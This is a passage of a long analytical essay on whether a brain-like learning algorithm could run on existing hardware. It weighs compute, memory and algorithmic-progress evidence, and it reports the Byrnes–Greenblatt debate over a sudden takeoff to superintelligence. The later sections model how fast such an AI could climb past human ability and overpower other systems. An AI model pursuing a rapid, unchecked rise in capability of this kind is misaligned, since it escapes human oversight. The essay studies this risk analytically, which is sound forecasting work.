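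At one byte each, 10^14 synapses come to between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte after his correction. That is still too much for one gaming card, though between five and forty-two could hold it. His critics answered that the amount of information is the wrong measure, because fast programs often take up more space than compact ones. They keep several copies of the same data or store results they would otherwise have to recalculate. Compressing the brain's knowledge might therefore save memory but require more arithmetic. Which side is right depends on the algorithm, and until someone finds it, the gaming-chip estimate is only a possibility.

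The connections between chips also limit how fast a learner can run, which matters most for the 42-minute figure. To live thirty years in that time, a learner must run 400,000 times faster than a person. If the brain works in steps of about a hundredth of a second, as Cannell's figure of 100 cycles a second implies, each step must take 25 nanoseconds. Light travels about five metres through optical fibre in 25 nanoseconds, and a large data centre is hundreds of metres long, so the chips could not exchange signals across the building before the next step was due. If each step needed one ten-microsecond exchange between distant chips, thirty years would take at least twelve days, however many chips the developer added. Packing the learner into a few racks would shorten the distances but leave it with far less bandwidth.

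Both limits ease if many copies of the learner gather experience at the same time and share one set of synapses, as Byrnes imagined with his ten eight-year-olds. The chips can then fetch a synapse's strength once and use it for every copy. With 400 copies, each would need only about four weeks of experience and could run at a thousand times human speed, which leaves the ten microseconds for each exchange. The whole run would again take 42 minutes. So the FLOP count is right only if 400 lives of four weeks can teach as much as one life of thirty years when the copies constantly pool what they learn. Byrnes expected such pooling to work only partly.

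Cannell described a similar choice between training a brain-sized model for one human lifetime and using the same compute to train a model a hundred times smaller on far more experience. Developers have so far chosen smaller models and more experience, which suits chips with fast arithmetic and limited memory. A brain-like algorithm would presumably use a larger model and less experience, which current chips suit less well.

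### How many copies

After training, the same chips can run the trained model. At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s is enough for 400,000 copies at human speed. Running around the clock, they could work as many hours as 1.7 million people working forty hours a week. Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per copy, the number of copies goes from 40 million down to 4,000.

The count again looks different in memory. The following table supposes that every copy has its own synapses, with no sharing.

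| Resource | A million H100s supply | One copy needs | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 400,000 |
| Memory traffic | 3.35 × 10^18 bytes/s | 10^15 bytes/s | 3,350 |
| Storage | 8 × 10^16 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 80 to 800 |

If Byrnes is right about how little the brain stores, the figure in the last row rises to between 80,000 and 800,000, and storage is no longer the main obstacle.

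Current AI services avoid the problem because many users share one set of parameters, and each conversation needs only a modest amount of extra memory. Even for these systems, FLOP/s is an unreliable guide to how much work the hardware can do. Performance in use can improve much faster than arithmetic speed, so Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) introduced an index in *The Epoch Brief* to measure it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

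Copies of a brain-like learner could share in the same way when its training ended, since their synapses would be identical. But their synapses would keep changing as they worked, so a copy that spent a year in a chemistry laboratory and one that spent it in a law firm would gradually need separate memories. The developer could store only the differences between copies, periodically merge what they had learned, or stop them from learning. The cluster could run close to 400,000 copies that stayed alike, but perhaps only a few hundred that each learned independently.

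## 2024 to 2026: evidence on whether a better algorithm can replace large amounts of compute

Grok 4 was trained with 500 human lifetimes of compute and is not an AGI, so an algorithm as efficient as the brain's would have to be more than 500 times as efficient as the methods of 2025. No such algorithm exists yet to test, but researchers have measured how much compute earlier algorithmic improvements saved and how much experience today's programs need to learn something new.

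### Where the savings came from

Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate in 2024. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and worked out how much less compute the later ones needed to predict text equally well. The compute needed fell roughly threefold a year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. If this progress came from a steady supply of ideas that work at any scale of compute, another 1,000-fold reduction would take a little over six years.

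Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the ideas responsible. They took a small modern language model, put back the older version of one component, retrained it, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. They tested five components:

- the way the network keeps track of word order
- the functions its artificial neurons apply
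- the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a steady range
- the schedule that sets how large each adjustment is as training goes on
- the optimizer, which is the rule for turning errors into adjustments

None of these saved as much as a factor of two, and the choice of schedule hardly mattered.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including that from replacing an older type of network, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old network. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for changes they had not tested, such as better training data, which brought the total gain to about 76-fold. That left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

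Their explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Suppose a new method matches an old one as follows:

Old method with 10^16 FLOP = new method with 10^15 FLOP (a tenfold gain)

Old method with 10^22 FLOP = new method with 10^19 FLOP (a thousandfold gain)

A researcher comparing small models would report a tenfold gain. Another comparing large models years later would report a thousandfold gain and might credit the difference to further inventions, even though the method had not changed.

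The main improvement of this kind was the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text in order and carry forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at sizes from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating these trends gives a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and about 350-fold at 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023.

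Correcting how developers sized their networks gave another 3.7-fold gain. Until 2022, a popular rule led them to build networks too large for the amount of text they trained on, and this error wasted more compute as budgets grew. All the other changes together contributed a 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of seven of the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

The 350-fold figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments that used at most around a hundred-thousandth of 2023 compute budgets, and a small error in either trend would change it a great deal. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the conclusion that small models gained much less than large ones does not depend on the exact figure.

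This is mixed evidence for the overhang argument. It shows that a single design change can reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more, and the argument depends on a change of that kind. But the Transformer's advantage was greatest for developers who already had a lot of compute, whereas a brain-like algorithm would have to reach a high level of ability with little. At 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements researchers had invented since the LSTM together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100.

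### Why the estimates of yearly progress disagree

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) used these results to argue that the core learning algorithm of language models has barely improved since the Transformer. He put the gain since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He attributed most other progress to better data, methods for handling longer texts, and engineering that uses each chip more fully. Engineering gains of this kind are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

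His check was nanochat, a small language model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggested that this could break down as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

He chose these factors to show that his account was possible, without measuring them, and noted that he had no experience training language models. The factor for data is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from a carefully selected collection of educational texts.

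Byrnes was more interested in what happens after someone finds a new kind of algorithm than in language models. He thought the history of language models favoured the view that developers soon get close to the best performance an approach allows. The alternative view is that each approach holds thousands of small improvements, which take many years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute. He also expected the gains from better data to be irrelevant to a brain-like algorithm, because it would not get its abilities from human text.

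If he is right, the threefold yearly trend is of little use for predicting when such an algorithm might arrive, and it isn't evidence that large savings remain to be found. The best evidence for such savings would be the Transformer, which is a single case.

A much higher estimate came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the current name of the Singularity Institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls as later developers improve their methods. For each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year using the median across scores, or nearly 60 using a weighted average.

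The rates behind those summary figures vary widely. The compute needed fell by a factor of two a year at one score and by a factor of 30,000 a year at another. A critic argued that such results show the method is unreliable, and suspected that a few inefficient models were responsible. Grok 4 is the clearest example. Less than three months after its release, the Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar score with under a hundredth of the compute, and including that pair gives a rate of two billion times a year at that score. The main estimate excludes Grok 4. Also removing two other suspect models lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim about outliers and accepted that the compute needed to catch up falls by considerably more than a factor of three a year.

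Developers who are catching up also have help that the first developer to reach a given ability does not. They can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the analysis doesn't count the compute that went into the larger model. Some newer models also score higher because they do more computation while answering. MIRI's estimate is therefore a good guide to how fast an ability spreads once somebody has it, but not to how little compute the first AGI could need.

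The choice of measure makes a very large difference. The table shows how long a thousandfold saving would take at each of these rates. A saving of that size would reduce Cotra's median *k* from 1,000 to 1.

| Measure | Saving per year | Time for a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up, weighted average (MIRI) | 60× | 1.7 years |
| Catching up, median (MIRI) | 16× | 2.5 years |
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3× | 6.3 years |
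| Text prediction, reconstructed from known changes (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1× | 9.3 years |
| Core algorithm since 2018 (Byrnes) | 1.3× | 26 years |

The measured rate of improvement also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each fragment of text. These models get 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

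### Finding an algorithm with little compute

Scale dependence also affects how easily researchers could find a new algorithm. The research group Forethought examines the consequences in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency appeared to rise 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If nobody had been able to train with more than 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the Transformer.

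A major discovery can therefore look minor in small experiments. According to Forethought's figures, the Transformer was six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. A laboratory with a small budget might have doubted that even the sixfold gain was worth switching for.

A late discovery would also have a larger effect. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that is worth a factor of three today but would be worth a factor of 100 if found years later, when budgets had grown. This resembles the overhang argument, since hardware accumulates while the idea is missing. But larger budgets make such an idea harder to overlook. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have been obviously better than an LSTM.

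This puts some limit on how long a scale-dependent algorithm can stay hidden if somebody builds a rough version of it. But a brain-like algorithm might differ so much from existing networks that few people would try anything close to it.

The cost of searching for a brain-like learner depends on how large an experiment must be to show its advantage. If it beat existing methods even in small experiments, a single researcher could discover it, but nobody has after decades of trying, which is evidence against this possibility. If the advantage appeared only at 10^22 FLOP, each trial would cost about $14,000 at the price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, and a thousand trials would cost $14 million. Most university groups could not afford that, but an AI company easily could, so compute alone would not rule out such a search, though researchers would still need to know what to try.

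### Do people really learn from less?

The strongest reason to expect a better algorithm is that people learn from far fewer words than language models do. The June 2026 forum post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argues that most of this difference comes from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest would take more compute.

The post's main point is that adults bring a great deal of knowledge to any new task. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the things players normally recognise in a simple video game, such as ladders, keys and monsters. When the researchers hid the main visual cues together, people's finishing time rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. A program that had never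 relied on such cues was largely unaffected when the researchers removed several of them from a similar game.

This shows that prior knowledge explains much of people's speed at new games, but not how they acquired that knowledge within one childhood. Part of the post's answer is that children take in far more than words. From measurements of the retina, its author estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading language model.

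Byrnes objected in the comments that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss nearly all of that information. This strong objection suggests that the quantity of sensory data cannot explain why human learning is efficient, though touch and movement may still teach a child things that text does not.

The post also offers size as an explanation. Larger networks need less data to reach the same accuracy, and the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest language models have parameters. Because lifespan was fixed, evolution could add synapses more easily than experience. Byrnes thought this account was coherent but wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life, their circuits look nothing like a Transformer's, and in his view they don't learn by true imitation.

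The two also disagreed about how to count the experience of programs that build an internal model of a game from a small amount of real play, then practise inside that model. The post counts only the real play, so by its measure these programs learn from little experience. Byrnes would count the simulated play too. He argued that if a program learned chess from 40 million games, that number would still matter even if all but 100 of them were simulated. People also daydream and rehearse, but they have to stop paying attention to the world while they do it, so their real and imagined experience together fits within a lifetime. Byrnes's method is the right one for estimating compute, because a computer has to run every simulated game.

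He proposed a fairer test of whether people have a better algorithm, in which a program would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, then 30 hours of driving practice. He argued that no known algorithm could then drive like a person, and that if one could, companies would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of data. The post's author agreed that some ideas were missing but blamed the small computers in cars more, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

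The author concluded that training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times the compute available from the best gaming chip. That contradicts Byrnes's estimate that one such chip would be enough, but a requirement near that minimum would still allow an overhang in data centres. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year does about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and a thousand times that is less than three human lifetimes of compute. A bigger problem for the overhang is that the author expected a learner as data-efficient as a person to need more compute than the leading models of 2026, because most known ways of learning from less data do more computation on each example.

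Experiments with small amounts of text tend to support this. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 13. The organisers of the 2024 round found that entries trained with more compute tended to score higher, even though the amount of text was fixed. Presenting the text in order of difficulty has helped little, according to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*.

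Other methods get more benefit from a fixed collection of text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to write new documents related to the ones it already had, then added these to the training data. This recovered up to 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, but writing the documents required extra computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) saved both data and compute by first training a language model on patterns generated by simple random rules, which contained no language. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. This saving is far smaller than the several orders of magnitude that a brain-like algorithm would have to save.

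### Programs that learn new games by playing

Games allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can count how much a person and a program each play. A common test gives a program about two hours with each of 26 Atari games. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that passed the average human score, mainly by using larger networks than earlier programs had.

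EfficientZero V2 (2024), a program that plans with a learned model of each game, also passed the human reference. Its median score was 1.29 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In the shooting game Demon Attack, it scored 23,000 points to the human's 2,000. In Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any points, it scored 100 to the human's roughly 70,000.

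These programs start untrained, so their results show that existing methods can learn some simple games from as little play as a person needs. But people come to the same games with years of experience and still explore far better. Each game also requires a separate network trained only on that game.

Minecraft is a harder case, since finding a diamond takes thousands of actions in the right order. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned to do it from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, which is about five months of a person's waking hours. It practised only in its own simulation of the game. Earlier programs used 100 times as much data and did worse. The recordings came from people who already knew how to play, so Dreamer 4 did not have to work out how to play from scratch.

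The most demanding of these tests is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Chollet (2026) designed them to measure how efficiently a player works out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends on the number of actions a player needs, so a program cannot do well by trying everything. The organisation behind the test later relaxed its human standard from the second-best player to the median player who completes the level, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could spoil a good player's score (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*).

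By July, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was still only 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. They reached about 99% on the public games using existing models with no further training. Their software had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The same month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning as it played.

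In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on non-public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its published measures after the launch, so the exact margin over human players is uncertain.

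The 99.9% depends on software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard conditions, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7%. For December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%. People also remember their own reasoning as they play a game, so the scores with preserved reasoning seem the fairer comparison with humans.

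Current AI can therefore learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from less experience than most people need. This is strong evidence against the view that only a brain-like algorithm could do so. It also supports the view that prior knowledge accounts for much of the speed at which people learn, since these models have more prior knowledge than any person.

But it is not evidence of an algorithm that needs little compute. The models' parameters do not change during play, so the models keep everything they learn about a game in their notes and working memory. They gained the ability to learn this way by training on far more text than anyone could read. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

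Some entries in the 2026 competition ran on very little hardware, which can make them seem to need less compute than they did. The entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours on one graphics card. It used a compressed version of a 176-billion-parameter language model that another developer had already trained. The nine hours leave out nearly all the compute used to create the system.

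A few small programs did start from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a Transformer for an hour and a half on one gaming chip, using roughly 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the compute in a human lifetime. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern, and the solver must produce the next. The Transformer solved 44% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the earliest version of the test, and 7% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. Learning with much less compute is clearly possible when the task is narrow. But Vakde's Transformer trained only on these puzzles, and its training examples already contained every concept that the test required.

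### What would count as evidence

A brain-like algorithm would combine strengths that these programs have only separately.

| Program | Starting point | Result compared with people | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | A model trained on vast amounts of human data | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Needed far more than a lifetime's reading first |
| EfficientZero V2 | No knowledge | Better on 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play | Separate network for each game; explores poorly |
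| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours of recorded human play | Finds diamonds, as human players do | Learned one game, from skilled players |
| Vakde's Transformer | No knowledge | 44% on puzzles that people find easy | Can only do this type of puzzle |

To count as evidence, a program would have to start without a pretrained model and learn from about as much experience as a person has had by some age, counting any experience it imagined. It would then have to learn many kinds of unfamiliar task as quickly as that person, without forgetting earlier ones. Its total compute would also have to be within a few orders of magnitude of what a brain uses by that age. No published result comes close to meeting all these conditions.

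The test could use a learner on the scale of a small animal, as Cotra proposed, or of a young child, rather than an adult. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in its first two years, which would cost less than $90,000 on rented chips if arithmetic were the only expense. An algorithm that needed a hundred times as much compute would still cost under $9 million to test. Many companies have been able to afford that for several years, but they don't have an algorithm that would pass.

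## 2025 and 2026: would such an algorithm bring a sudden arrival and a fast takeoff?

If someone writes an algorithm that passes such a test, the speed of the takeoff will depend heavily on how useful its earlier versions were. If they were nearly useless, there would be little warning, and the finished algorithm would have a large surplus of hardware to run on. If they learned inefficiently but were still worth running, companies would already have filled their largest clusters with them. Byrnes (2025) argued for the first possibility in *Foom & Doom 1*. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for the second in a long reply to the post.

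### Little warning

Byrnes starts by claiming that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million copies of one small circuit with roughly six layers. He regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out random, and he notes that people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but these contradict one another, and simulations of them have no practical use so far. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build something with the cortex's abilities.

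Language models pick up human abilities quickly because they imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks this imitation also keeps them from going far beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would start from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did. It would learn from other people only as a child does, for example by asking what a puzzling remark means instead of repeating it. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without any grammatical language created a new sign language together. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without grammatical text would do the same.

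So for most of its development the new learner would look worse than existing language models. Byrnes compares it then to probabilistic programming, a small field with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, which most people in AI ignore. The learner would attract attention only once it did something language models could not, such as making a new contribution to research or opening a large new market. To do that, it would have to use language and reason well, and any obstacle to superintelligence that Byrnes could think of would already have stopped it from getting this far. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

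He therefore guessed that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. By his account, the widely read scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Once a learner had human-level understanding, its developers would still have plenty of easy improvements to make, such as adding neurons, speeding it up, making it more curious, or merging what many copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers about how the brain works.

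Christiano's 2018 argument implies that developers would use those easy improvements before AI reached human level, to compensate for whatever it still lacked. Byrnes replied that gradual progress requires an obstacle that lets an AI do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he could not see what that obstacle would be.

In calendar time, Byrnes put the gap at two years or less. Doing thirty person-years of work in two years would take a team of fifteen. At the low end, a single training run could pass both thresholds in the same week. He expected each run to take perhaps a couple of weeks on hardware such as ten H100s, because developers would speed up the program before starting a long run. This looks a little optimistic by his own figures, since ten H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need about eight weeks to do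 the 2 × 10^22 FLOP that he guessed training would take.

None of this requires AI that improves itself. In terms of Bostrom's formula, Byrnes expects the new algorithm's recalcitrance to be so low that a small human team could supply enough optimisation power. AI good enough to do AI research would appear only near the end, and would shorten the remaining time. Because training would cost little, the team would not have to sell an early version to pay for the next one. Superintelligence might therefore arrive before the new kind of AI had affected the economy at all.

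Byrnes also doubted that a more gradual rise would help much. He thought a far better AGI could still outbid or defeat all the mediocre ones, even if they had already been at work for five years. Even if the rise had five stages, he thought at least one would be large enough to be decisive. He did not estimate how large a stage would have to be, or how much ability extra compute would add, so his case depends mainly on his being unable to think of an obstacle.

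### Weaker versions on larger clusters

Greenblatt replied that before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have a poor version that wastes most of its compute. That version would first become useful on a very large cluster, which has enough compute to make up for the waste. Greenblatt expected that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, a company would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

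The obstacle is compute efficiency. Greenblatt imagines a first version that needs a thousand human lifetimes of compute to match top experts, but is already better than people at some particular tasks. Reducing that to one lifetime would take a lot of research. In the meantime, developers could go further only by adding chips, as fast as they could buy them or manufacturers could make them. Greenblatt conceded that growth would still be fast if the big data centres built for language models were "just lying around".

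A simple core would not necessarily shorten the research. According to Greenblatt, a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developers still needed many years to get from the basic idea to present systems. The brain also seems more complicated than a language model. Byrnes expects neuroscience to help solve all the remaining problems at once, but Greenblatt considers this unlikely.

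Another participant drew a similar conclusion from evolution, which can only build on changes that are useful when they appear. If the brain's algorithm contains, say, twenty innovations, each must have helped some animal on its own. Developers might find a few of them, build an AGI that was expensive or not very clever, and then work for years on the rest. A third participant objected that engineers who copy a finished design build in a different order. Someone who takes apart a steam engine and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

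Byrnes answered that a half-finished learner might be useful to an animal even if a language model could do everything it does better. The reply is fair, but it has become less alarming as language models have improved. A learner that has to outdo the AI of late 2026 to get noticed could already be a capable scientist. As Byrnes says, less work would then separate it from superintelligence, but it would also arrive in a world with some experience of powerful AI.

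Greenblatt expected developers to get useful results earlier by combining the new algorithm with imitation, perhaps using 10^26 FLOP to train on the best human data. Byrnes thought this would do more harm than good. He imagined a woman with a module in her brain that made her say whatever she had heard other people say in the same situation, which he thought would get in the way of her understanding. He agreed that predicting what someone would say is useful, but distinguished this from automatically saying it. Greenblatt replied that what matters is whether developers can make any use of recorded human behaviour, and he took language models as a sign that they can.

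Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy, quite unlike the picture of a brain in a basement, implies that language models would first take over a substantial share of human work. The new algorithm would then beat the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of compute.

### How much compute the climb takes

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero passed through the human range without imitating human players. Greenblatt used DeepMind's published results to compare two points in the training of one version. After 15 hours, its Elo rating was about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours, its rating was about 4,000, somewhat above that of the best. If the program used its hardware at a constant rate, it had done 2.7 times as much computation by the second point as by the first.

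Greenblatt converted this into standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out a group is. Someone two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of the group. If there are 100,000 to a million Go players and their skill follows a bell curve, the thousandth-best and the best are up to about 1.9 standard deviations apart. That suggests a gain of roughly four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt widened the estimate to two to four, because progress within one run can look misleadingly fast and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

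Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, expected a tenfold increase in effective compute to improve AI near the level of top human experts by only about 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt also considered measuring progress by rank among human experts, where a tenfold increase improves an AI's rank by a factor of twenty, say from thousandth to fiftieth. Greenblatt preferred standard deviations because ranks seemed to understate gains at and beyond the top of the human range.

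Suppose a learner starts as a skilled human, two standard deviations above the median, and has to reach 7.5. That is about three above the best human player, and on a bell curve only one person in 30 trillion would be that good. The climb is 5.5 standard deviations:

extra compute needed = 10^(5.5 / gain per tenfold increase)

Gain of 3: 10^1.83 ≈ 70 times as much compute

Gain of 1.2: 10^4.58 ≈ 40,000 times as much compute

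The climb could then take weeks or years, depending on how much hardware is still unused when the learner first reaches the skilled human level. The table assumes that reaching that level takes a month of training and that the largest cluster has a million H100-equivalents. The last two columns give the climb, in standard deviations, that the rest of the cluster could support.

| Chips used at first success | *k* | Compute in reserve | Climb at 1.2 per tenfold | Climb at 3 per tenfold |
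|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 100,000× | 6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000× | 3.6 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10× | 1.2 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | none | 0 | 0 |

If a learner first succeeds on ten chips, the cluster already has enough compute for the whole climb, even at the slower rate. Anyone who controlled the cluster could complete the climb with a few larger training runs. If it first succeeds only on the whole cluster, there is no spare compute, so its owner must run it for longer or wait for better chips and algorithms. Better chips and algorithms have together given developers about a tenfold gain each year, according to Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast. With that yearly gain, the climb would take nearly two years at the faster rate and about four and a half at the slower one.

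So the overhang at first success determines the speed. The dispute between Byrnes and Greenblatt is largely the old dispute over *k*. Byrnes's guess of 0.02 is close to the first row, while Greenblatt's wasteful first version is in the last row, along with Cotra's original median.

The same distinction explains why both sides can cite Go. Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, as Greenblatt pointed out, because programmers had to wait for faster machines and better ideas. AlphaGo Zero went from the level of a strong professional to beyond the best in 25 hours because its developers already had both when they started the run.

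These figures are rough. Greenblatt's 1.2 applies to AI at the level of top humans, so using it for the whole climb is an extrapolation. The higher rate comes from a game, which a computer can practise at any speed. If memory traffic limits the learner, one with a *k* of 1 would need about 120,000 chips for its month of training, and the reserve would fall from 1,000× to about 8×. But even a learner in the last row could multiply quickly after training, since by the arithmetic alone the same cluster could run about 400,000 copies of it.

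Which row applies depends partly on who develops the algorithm. Byrnes expects developers to make the program efficient before they try a long run, which makes sense for a small team paying for its own chips. A company with a large cluster has an incentive to try the long run first, because running an inefficient program may be quicker than improving it. But the company would need a reason to take those chips away from language models. If the algorithm's advantage looked unimpressive in small tests, as the Transformer's did, the company might not run it on the cluster until it had become efficient.

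### If AI finds the algorithm

One objection to Byrnes is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profit potential, but answered with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. A proof would have brought a million dollars and lasting fame, but nobody had one in 2025. "I guess it's hard," Byrnes wrote. He added that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and suggested that the core of intelligence might be similar.

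On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day.

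The proof supports Byrnes's point that a solution can exist for a very long time before anyone finds it, but it does not yet support his suggestion that the solution may be simple. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge predicts that others will simplify it enormously, in the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At present, the proof looks more like the many separate insights that Hanson expected intelligence to need than like a single key idea.

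The proof also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would never become independent researchers, and would help in the search for a new kind of AI only as search engines and programming software do. Claude contributed far more than that. Alpöge guided it through months of work, but wrote that near the end it "far outpaced" him. The proof doesn't affect Byrnes's other answer, which was that even if language models did discover the new algorithm, he was mainly concerned with what would happen afterwards.

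Forecasters had not expected the proof so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July, though many users update their predictions only occasionally. Forecasts of when a brain-like algorithm will be discovered could be wrong by as much.

Commentators disagree about how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks that solving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical work of improving AI models, but that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

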